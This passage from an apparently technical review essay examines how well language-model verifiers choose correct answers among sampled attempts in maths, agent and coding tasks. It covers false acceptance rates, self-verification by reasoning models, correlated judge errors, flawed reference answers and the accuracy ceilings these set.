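When Pro generated the answers, it was also a better verifier than Flash on all four benchmarks. The logic puzzles in LiveBench Reasoning are especially informative because the two models did about equally well on them without selection. Self-verification then added 34 correct answers for Pro and 19 for Flash, and their solve rates can't explain that difference. Each result comes from a single run because the full procedure cost up to about $650 per question, so the small differences on AIME mean little.

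Zhao and colleagues also found that a stronger reasoning model was a far better verifier on a deliberately hard test, which they built from cases that had caused trouble in their selection experiments. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, accepted 76.5% of the correct solutions and 69% of the wrong ones, a t/f of about 1.1. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, accepted all the correct solutions and 31% of the wrong ones, a t/f of about 3.2.

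### Why better answers may be easier to verify

Subtler errors would lower t/f as models grow, but Zhao and colleagues describe an opposing effect they call implicit scaling.

They looked only at questions for which at least one candidate was correct. The verifier's accuracy on these questions rose with the number of candidates, even though it had more wrong answers to rule out. They explain this by differences in quality among correct solutions. Some reach the right answer with gaps or small mistakes in the reasoning, and a verifier may reject them. A larger pool is more likely to include a carefully argued solution that the verifier accepts with confidence.

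Zhao and colleagues infer that selection should also become more effective with stronger models, because their correct solutions will be better argued, which would raise t in the formula. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the number of samples from one model, not its strength. A stronger model might also argue more convincingly for wrong answers, which would raise f. Implicit scaling is therefore a reason why t/f could keep rising, but it doesn't show that it will.

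### Frontier models choosing among parallel attempts

The models in these experiments are now old or small. More recent studies test selection on agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) has the clearest comparison of small and large verifiers. The study collected 32 attempts per task from Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and had three models choose the best attempt. The two small verifiers were Qwen3.5-9B itself and Tmax-9B, a version of it trained for command-line work. The large one was GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen attempt succeeded.

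| Verifier | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4 | 37.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Perfect verifier | 85.0 | 56.2 |

GLM-5.2 achieved 53% of the possible improvement on the first benchmark and 65% on the second, compared with 28% to 45% for the small models. On one task, only one of 32 attempts succeeded. Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of them successful, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that actually succeeded.

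The large verifier, GLM-5.2, kept its advantage over the small verifiers when the attempts came from stronger generators. On attempts by Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2, the small verifiers achieved 22% to 47% of the possible improvement and GLM-5.2 achieved 52% to 74%. This is good evidence that a frontier model can still choose well among attempts by strong agents. But the study tested only one large verifier, so it can't show whether the benefit keeps growing among frontier models.

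Other results show that general capability is not enough to make a model a good judge. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time. Choosing among ten attempts with a written rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this to 38.4%, and the best judge reached 45.5%. GPT-5.2, also a frontier model, did slightly worse than no selection. These figures come from only 14 tasks, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

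A small verifier can also beat a large one with the right training. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on detailed annotations of agents' failures. Choosing from the same attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout reached 90.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%, and the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash 80.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0%, and Flash beat Pro, 77.4% to 75.8%. Most of Scout's training examples came from command-line tasks, which may explain its larger lead on Terminal-Bench. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-verification improved between Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but that models of similar size from different families differed in reliability.

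The gain from selection also depends on how the verifier works. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 to choose among ten of their own attempts at office tasks, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. Majority voting and simple judging added little. Selection helped more when the model was told to check claims against the source files, investigate points on which the attempts disagreed, and look for errors in points on which they all agreed. This raised average scores by 4.4 points for Gemini and 4.1 for Claude. A verifier with the same files and tools but without these instructions achieved about half of that gain.

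The instruction to question agreement matters because a model often repeats the same mistake across attempts. On one benchmark, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. A verifier that relies on agreement would accept those errors, however many attempts it compared.

Even with strong models, selection falls well short of coverage. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 with up to 16 attempts. Coverage kept rising, but neither the models' own choices nor GPT-5 as an outside verifier closed the gap. The gains from majority voting shrank with more attempts, while those from comparing attempts in pairs grew faster, though from a lower level.

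Training the generator and verifier together may help verification keep pace with generation. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to write solutions and to compare them in pairs, so its verification training covered the kinds of mistakes it was currently making. Selection with this model brought gains 7% to 9% larger than with standard reinforcement learning or training to score each solution separately. If the method works at larger scales, a verifier need not fall behind its generator, because it can be trained on the new errors that appear as the generator improves.

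### Training repeatedly on accepted outputs

Developers can also use selection to improve the generator. The model writes solutions, checks them and trains on the ones it accepts, then repeats the process. If larger models are better at verifying their own work, they might keep improving for longer.

Song and colleagues tested this with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the gain from selection fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer for the larger models than for the smaller ones. On MATH, the gain took about four rounds to fall that far. The models became more accurate, but part of the first-round improvement in the 7B and 14B models came from learning to put answers in the required format.

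The decline makes sense because training on accepted solutions makes the generator produce more solutions that its verifier will accept, including some wrong ones. Checking those again in the same way is unlikely to expose the errors. As the model comes to accept nearly everything it writes, t and f both approach 1, and selection removes almost nothing.

The models' solutions also became less varied. After more rounds of training, a small batch was more likely to contain a correct solution, but a large batch was less likely to contain one. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve fairly often, but had lost some of the rare correct solutions that make large batches useful.

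To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B model with two fixed verifiers. The loss of variety disappeared when they used the true answers to decide which solutions to keep, but remained when they used the 72B model, because on some problems the generator converged on wrong answers that the larger model accepted.

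## The case that selection helps less as the generator improves

As a generator improves, it stops making the mistakes that are easiest to notice, such as arithmetic slips or conclusions that contradict the reasoning. Its remaining mistakes look right, so a verifier is more likely to accept them. Strong models also check their work before they answer, so a second check by the same model, or one like it, will mostly approve what the first check approved.

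If this is correct, t/f moves towards 1 as models improve. This is a stronger claim than that good generators leave little room for improvement, because it implies that the relative gain can fall as well as the absolute gain.

### Errors that look right

Zhou and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each one as both generator and verifier. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 questions testing college-level knowledge, and 901 problems in logical and scientific reasoning. Every model answered every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged eight answers from each set of 64, half of them wrong where possible.

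Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so comparing error detection across all problems would confuse problem difficulty with generator strength. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the generators only on problems that each had got wrong at least once. In maths, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. They accepted most correct answers from every generator, and slightly more from the stronger ones.

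The table shows what a rise of that size would do to selection. The solve rates are invented, and t is 0.95 throughout.

| Solve rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy after selection | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The better generator still gives the user more correct answers, but it would have done almost as well without selection.

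One of the paper's examples shows how the same verifier can catch a weak model's error and miss a strong one's. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 contain two odd numbers and one is 2 with 2, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added them all together, including the case with an odd sum, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and calculated the right answer itself.

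GPT-4o overlooked the pair of 2s, then reasoned consistently to an answer of 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, even though it had solved the same problem correctly while judging the other solution.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers. These surface errors were less common in wrong solutions from more capable generators. The evidence is slightly circular, because a polished solution that fools verifiers might also fool GPT-4.1-mini, but the trend is consistent with the rejection rates.

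The fall in rejection rates also appeared with Qwen3-235B, a much larger verifier, with verifiers told to solve the problem before judging, and with two verifiers that reason at length. Those last two had the advantage of catching more errors on easier problems, a trend the ordinary verifiers did not show.

Newer models show a similar tendency. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4, on maths and general knowledge. Three small commercial models judged each answer, first without the generator's explanation and then with it. Each generator's score measured how often its explanations led the judges to the right verdict, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate generators tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because the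 judges missed more of their wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, through its training. They looked at wrong answers to GSM8K problems that the judges had accepted before seeing any explanation. After reading the explanation, the judges rejected 71.7% of these answers at one stage of training and 60.2% after preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes every answer more fluent, including the wrong ones. However, the judges were much weaker than the best generators and had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so stronger verifiers might do better.

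An early sign of the same problem appears in *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), which reports that judges comparing a right and a wrong maths answer picked the right one much more reliably when it came from the more capable model. The paper suggests that capable models write more convincingly. A judge that relies on convincing writing will do worse at choosing among a single model's outputs, because they are all written in much the same way.

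### Where the gain peaks, and why larger verifiers barely help

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much selection raised accuracy. GPT-4o judged all 64 answers to each problem, and accuracy after selection was the share of accepted answers that were correct, averaged over problems. The main results come from 181 maths problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average.

The gain was largest for weak to medium generators. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before selection and 2.5 points after, an unusually large reduction of about three quarters. Across all the problems in each subject area, selection mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one.

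A peak like this can appear even if the verifier's error rates never change. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers as the generators improved, which is better evidence that errors became harder to detect.

Selection had little room to improve a generator that was already strong on these problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93.8% of them without selection and 95.4% with GPT-4o as the verifier, a relative gain of about 0.26. GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it answered the problems itself.

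Zhou and colleagues found that a better verifier helped less when the generator was strong, because both verifiers they compared, GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, missed most of the errors. GPT-4o's advantage also shrank on the easiest problems, where both recognized correct answers, and on the hardest, where neither was reliable. With strong generators, the gain from selection never exceeded about 10 points for either verifier.

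How these models verify helps explain the results on hard problems. They tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's, so when that answer is wrong, they reject correct candidates. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own working. In one case, the correct probability was 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

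This method can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, and if the generator's errors are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of the wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation for below-chance results on some hard reasoning questions.

A moderately better solver is not much better at verifying answers to hard problems. On maths problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 (the average of t and 1 − f, where guessing gives 0.5). On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.75, higher than that of models that solved only half. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to be good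 enough at solving a problem before it can reliably judge answers to it.

Today's leading models can solve most of these problems, so they would probably pass that threshold. But the generators they would now check fail on harder problems, where the same difficulty may arise again.

Being good at solving problems doesn't guarantee being good at verifying solutions either. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both answered almost everything correctly, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. As the problem about primes shows, a model that can find the right answer may still accept someone else's plausible argument for a wrong one.

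### Models that already check their own work

The second part of the pessimistic case is about models that check their own answers. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine datasets covering maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. Most of their verification results come from 21 of these models, none of which are base models. The gains reported below are verifier gains, meaning the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy.

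Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and more accurate models gained no more from it than less accurate ones. Gains were slightly larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more of the wrong answers that they or models in the same family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

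Training in reasoning seems to strengthen this pattern. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after such training. It raised their accuracy as solvers by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-verification. They became better at verifying answers from other model families.

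Lu and colleagues suspected that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models that checked their work unprompted were also the ones that gained almost nothing from a separate self-check.

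This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A model can write "wait" without finding an error, and these families differ in many other ways. A simpler explanation is that a model that relies on a false claim while solving a problem will probably rely on it again while checking. Whether the model has already corrected the errors it can detect, as in the first explanation, or could never detect its errors, as in the second, checking with the same model would add little, but another verifier might still help.

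A related effect occurs with simple facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes three stages in learning a fact. With too little exposure, a model can neither state the fact nor recognize it. With more, it can recognize the fact but not state it, and eventually it can do both. Selection by the same model can help only at the middle stage, so the benefit disappears as the model's knowledge becomes more complete. More reasoning didn't make the models better verifiers overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

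### Why two studies of self-verification disagree

These results seem to contradict those of Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gain from self-verification rose with training compute. They disagree partly because Lu and colleagues measured the absolute gain, which can fall while the relative gain rises. Song and colleagues found no consistent upward trend in the absolute gain either.

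The rest of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models tested. Song and colleagues mainly tested base models from older families, which had no reasoning training. Lu and colleagues note that in their own study, the older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also gained more from self-verification than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. When they compared Qwen models before and after training, f for the models' own answers rose. The choice between absolute and relative gain cannot explain that rise.

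This evidence still doesn't show that the relative gain fell, because the trained models also solved more problems and accepted more of their correct answers. Lu and colleagues don't report relative gains. So there is strong evidence that reasoning models gain less from checking themselves in absolute terms, but weaker evidence that they gain less in relative terms.

### Whether independent verifiers restore the gain

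Defenders of selection can reply that these results show the limits of verifiers that are similar to the generator, and that a different model would catch what the generator misses. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the verifier and generator came from different model families, which seems to support this.

But their comparison favours verifiers from other families. For a strong verifier such as Qwen3-32B, the self-verification figure covers only its own answers, while the figure for other families averages over many weaker generators. Weaker generators make more errors, and their errors are easier to spot, so the gain from verifying other families would be larger even if family made no difference. A fairer test would give several equally capable verifiers the same answers from one strong generator.

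Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of the text. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller. The same caution applies, because models that write similar solutions are often similar in ability too.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. They measured how much more often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, than their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked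 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate.

Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier whose mistakes differ from the generator's should help, but that such verifiers may become harder to find as models improve. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the questions were multiple choice, so the trend may differ for current models and longer answers.

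Using many verifiers does not get around the problem if their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and calculated how many independent judges they were worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel did no better than its best member, except for a 0.2-point difference on one dataset, which Kohli attributes to noise.

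The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is different from checking a long solution. Kohli found a similar overlap when judges chose between pairs of responses, but the exact figure may not apply to maths or code. The study does show that a model from another family doesn't necessarily make independent errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. When a generator is more accurate than its verifier, selection can therefore discard correct answers as well as keep wrong ones.

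### Verifiers with more information or better training

Another way to restore the gain from selection is to give the verifier something the generator didn't have. Zhu and colleagues tried this by rewriting the explanations that judges read. Making the explanations simpler or better organized didn't reliably help, and neither did using more tentative wording when the model was less confident.

New information did help. For maths, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and noted where they disagreed, which made errors easier to spot for all three generators on both benchmarks. Such comparisons didn't work reliably for factual questions, but having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the separate claims in an explanation and flag doubtful ones helped in every case. All three generators had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding information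 still helps with much stronger ones.

*SAFE* (2026) tested newer generators on questions that require combining several pieces of information. Its verifier checks each step of the reasoning against evidence. It raised average accuracy from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, which cut their error rates by 20% and 25%. These improvements are worthwhile, but selection alone may not account for all of them because the system also corrects faulty reasoning.

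Better training can improve self-verification even without outside information. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training small models on verification made them much more accurate at judging their own solutions and also better at judging other models' solutions. Training only on problem-solving improved verification little and sometimes made it worse. This suggests that reasoning models are weak at verifying their own work partly because of what developers train them to do.

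The same training also helped models find and correct errors while solving a problem. That raises the solve rate, which leaves less room for a separate selection step to improve it. Better verification may therefore improve the generator's first answer rather than increase the gain from choosing among several.

GLM-5.2's success in choosing among its own attempts at command-line tasks, described in the previous section, also counts against the strong form of the pessimistic view. A strong verifier can examine the commands an agent ran and their results, and may find failures there that it would miss in a well-written maths solution.

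### When the reference answers are wrong

All of these studies measure correctness by comparing outputs with reference answers. This comparison becomes less reliable as generators approach the accuracy of the people who write those answers.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts, and graded the answers against the experts' own numerical results. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, solved 49 of the 50 with web search and the ability to run code. At that level, selection could add at most two percentage points, and only if some attempt solved the remaining problem, which none of the five systems solved.

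Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra was right in every one of these cases. Because they re-examined only answers marked wrong, they could have missed cases where an expert and the model made the same mistake.

Errors in the reference answers can make a good verifier look bad, and the effect grows as the generator gets stronger. Suppose the reference is wrong for 4 problems out of 100, a perfect verifier judges one answer to each problem, and no wrong answer happens to match a wrong reference.

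| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really correct | 50 | 96 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 2 | 4 |
| All answers marked wrong | 52 | 8 |
| Measured false acceptance rate | 4% | 50% |

The verifier makes no mistakes with either generator, so it accepts the correct answers that the reference marks as wrong. These make up half of the stronger generator's apparent errors. A researcher who trusted the reference would conclude that the stronger generator's errors were much harder to detect.

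Wrong reference answers could have affected the results of Zhou and colleagues. They compared answers with the reference in several ways, which guards against differences in format but not against a wrong reference. They also kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and a problem with a wrong reference is especially likely to meet that condition. Wrong references probably don't explain most of the rise in f from 0.32 to 0.83, since surface errors also became rarer and a verifier accepted a real mistake in the problem about primes. But for a generator as accurate as Astra, they could account for much of the measured false acceptance rate unless experts recheck the disputed answers.

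## The case that false acceptances set a ceiling no amount of sampling can pass

The third position doesn't depend on whether errors become harder to detect. As the formula implies, accuracy after selection on a task levels off at the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Nobody disputes that this ceiling exists, but its importance depends on its height. Suppose the solve rate is 0.5 and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. If it also accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 99.9%, and few users would notice it. If it accepts half of the wrong answers, the ceiling is 64%.

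### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for short Python programs in a study first posted in November 2024. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks with a few tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) had already shown that HumanEval's tests miss many errors. It introduced EvalPlus, which generates far more tests by using language models and automatically varying existing inputs. According to the *EvalPlus Poster*, HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per task and the extended version averages 764.1.

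Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was correct. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance. The models ranged from early open ones, such as CodeGen and Vicuna, to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Each generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The study left out tasks on which some program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the verifier accepted every correct program (t = 1) and its only errors were false acceptances.

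Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the falsely accepted programs. One was supposed to sort a list of number words but dropped duplicates. Another gave the right output but was too slow on large inputs. For a third task, some programs raised an error when given an empty list, while the reference solution returned an empty list. The task description doesn't specify how to handle that input, so a user might have accepted those programs.

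The falsely accepted programs also broke more of the instructions on naming, line length and comments than the correct ones did, whichever model wrote them. A style check might therefore catch some of them, but the study didn't test this.

### Why a weak model may never catch up

Suppose a strong model answers once, while a weak model keeps sampling until a program passes the tests. The weak model's accuracy can't exceed the fraction of its passing programs that are correct. If the strong model's single-sample accuracy is higher than that fraction, the weak model will remain less accurate however many samples it draws.

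Stroebl and colleagues found that false acceptances set a ceiling that more sampling could not pass for many of the weaker models they compared with GPT-4o. Across models from several developers, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that repeated sampling can raise its accuracy on HumanEval from 56% with a single sample to at most about 72%. They divide the tasks into an easy group (58% of tasks), which the model solves 87% of the time, and a hard group (42%), which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. As a result, about 96% of accepted programs are correct on the easy tasks but only 37% on the hard ones, which averages to about 72% over all tasks. However many samples it drew, the model could not match one that solved 75% of the tasks at the first attempt.

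This argument compares a weak model that uses selection with a strong one that doesn't, which is the relevant comparison for someone hoping to save money by sampling from a cheap model. The weak model still gains 16 points from selection in this example, so the argument doesn't show that selection is useless for it.

The low ceiling comes mainly from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks. Iyengar found an even more uneven pattern on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, where the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few.

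When false acceptances are rare, a small batch of samples may not come close to the ceiling. Iyengar proved that with N samples, false acceptances lower accuracy by at most N times their average rate, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. At a rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point with ten samples. With 1,000 samples, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the loss.

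Stroebl and colleagues tested only programming, but their argument applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong output. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* reports a similar problem in maths, where a solution can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Such solutions appeared across models and datasets, and drawing more samples did not reduce the problem. Checking only the final answer therefore overestimates what sampling can achieve for a user who needs a valid argument.

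### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

A program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program 1, subtracted a penalty for each false acceptance, and scored 0 if nothing passed. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, allowed up to 200 attempts per task, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the samples in a different order each time.

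With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model. These results would hold even if computing cost nothing.

The two groups of HumanEval tasks show why the best limit is so low. The table gives the expected results for 100 tasks, calculated from the figures for Llama 3.1 8B.

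| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | No program | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 | 44.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 47.2 | −4.3 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 46.1 | −17.1 |
| Unlimited | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 | 43.2 | −41.9 |

The number of correct programs keeps rising, but after the second attempt, each further attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones. By then, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard. The best limit is two attempts if the penalty for a wrong program is 1, and one attempt if it is 4.

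More generally, if the penalty is c, another attempt is worthwhile only if a program accepted on that attempt would be correct with probability above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 80% for a penalty of 4. On the hard tasks here, an accepted program would be correct with probability 37%, so repeated rejections, which suggest that a task is hard, are a good reason to stop.

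The score falls only if the user can choose to give no answer. Someone who must submit something, as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, would do best to keep sampling. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate the penalty in any real application. They found that the error share rose more slowly with extra attempts for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. They could not explain this difference between models.

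### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Programs that pass the tests are less likely to be wrong when they come from stronger models, but stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass, using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The ranking of models by false acceptance rate almost matched their ranking by solve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP (1 is a perfect match).

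EvalPlus's solve rates for four models from 2023 show both trends. The first two columns give the percentage of MBPP programs that passed each set of tests. The other two are calculated from these, assuming that every program that passed the extended tests also passed the original ones.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | False acceptance rate | Error share among accepted |
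|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 72.9 | 57.9 | 36% | 21% |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2 | 59.9 | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5 | 69.7 | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5 | 70.7 | 44% | 15% |

Out of every 100 programs, Gemini Pro wrote 42.1 wrong ones, of which 15.0 passed the original tests. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 29.3 wrong ones, of which 12.8 passed. The tests missed a larger fraction of GPT-4 Turbo's errors (12.8/29.3, or 44%, versus 15.0/42.1, or 36%), but wrong programs made up a smaller fraction of its programs that passed (12.8/83.5, or 15%, versus 15.0/72.9, or 21%).

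Users can judge from the error share how far to trust a program that has passed the tests, while the false acceptance rate measures how well the tests catch a model's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's error share would have been 13% instead of 15% if the tests had caught its mistakes as well as they caught Gemini Pro's.

These figures also show that the argument about weak models depends on a large difference in ability. About 79% of Gemini Pro's accepted programs were correct, which is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's single-sample accuracy of 71%. Because the 79% is pooled over tasks, it probably overstates the accuracy Gemini Pro could reach by resampling, but it gives no reason to think that Gemini Pro couldn't match GPT-4 Turbo.

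The false acceptance rate is about 21 times as high for GPT-4o as for Vicuna-7B. By the odds condition given earlier, GPT-4o still has a lower error share if its odds of writing a correct program are more than about 21 times as high. For example, if Vicuna-7B solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-4o would have to solve it more than about 70% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models have a higher error share because they understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Iyengar's result counts against this, because a wrong program from a weaker model was less likely to pass. The same verifier has lower precision when it checks a weaker model's programs, which is enough to explain the higher error share.

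False acceptances rise, probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only on unusual ones. Ambiguous tasks may also contribute, because extended tests that reject a reasonable reading of a task have the same effect as a wrong reference answer. Stroebl and colleagues expected ambiguity to affect weak and strong models similarly but did not test this.

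### Resetting the pass mark and adding tests

Users can adjust the pass mark of a verifier that gives scores. Iyengar tested the effect of doing so on 19 reward models that scored answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. With the same pass mark for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, about as many as chance would produce.

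The reward models had given higher scores to all of the stronger generator's answers, right and wrong. Suppose a pass mark of 0.5 accepts 90% of a weak generator's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If every score rises by 0.1 with a stronger generator, the same mark might accept 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Raising the mark to 0.6 would restore the original rates.

This is good evidence that false acceptances can rise simply because an old pass mark has become too lenient, even if errors are no harder to distinguish from correct answers. However, Iyengar compared only two generators from one family and counted which way each reward model's error rate moved, not by how much. The adjustment also requires some human-marked answers from the new generator, so a user has to measure the verifier again whenever the generator changes. It removes the extra false acceptances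 but doesn't make the reward model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Unit tests either pass or fail a program, so the equivalent of raising a verifier's pass mark is to add more tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, the extended tests rejected programs that the original tests had accepted, which cut the measured success rates of language models by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts.

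The choice of tests seems to matter more than the number. A reduced version of the extended HumanEval set averages 16.1 tests per task, not many more than the original 9.6, and was almost as effective as the full extended set. EvalPlus could run a reference solution for every task to find the right output for each new input, but a user who wants a new program has no such solution. Stroebl and colleagues point out that human-written tests are also rare in practice, and that tests written by a language model can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

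### Asking more judges

When the verifier is a language model, another way to raise the ceiling is to use several judges and accept an answer only if most of them accept it. If the judges' mistakes were independent and each judge was right more often than not, a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

Iyengar tested this by sending each call to a random judge from the pool of eight described earlier. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Asking more judges about such an answer only makes its acceptance more certain.

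| | One call | Nine calls |
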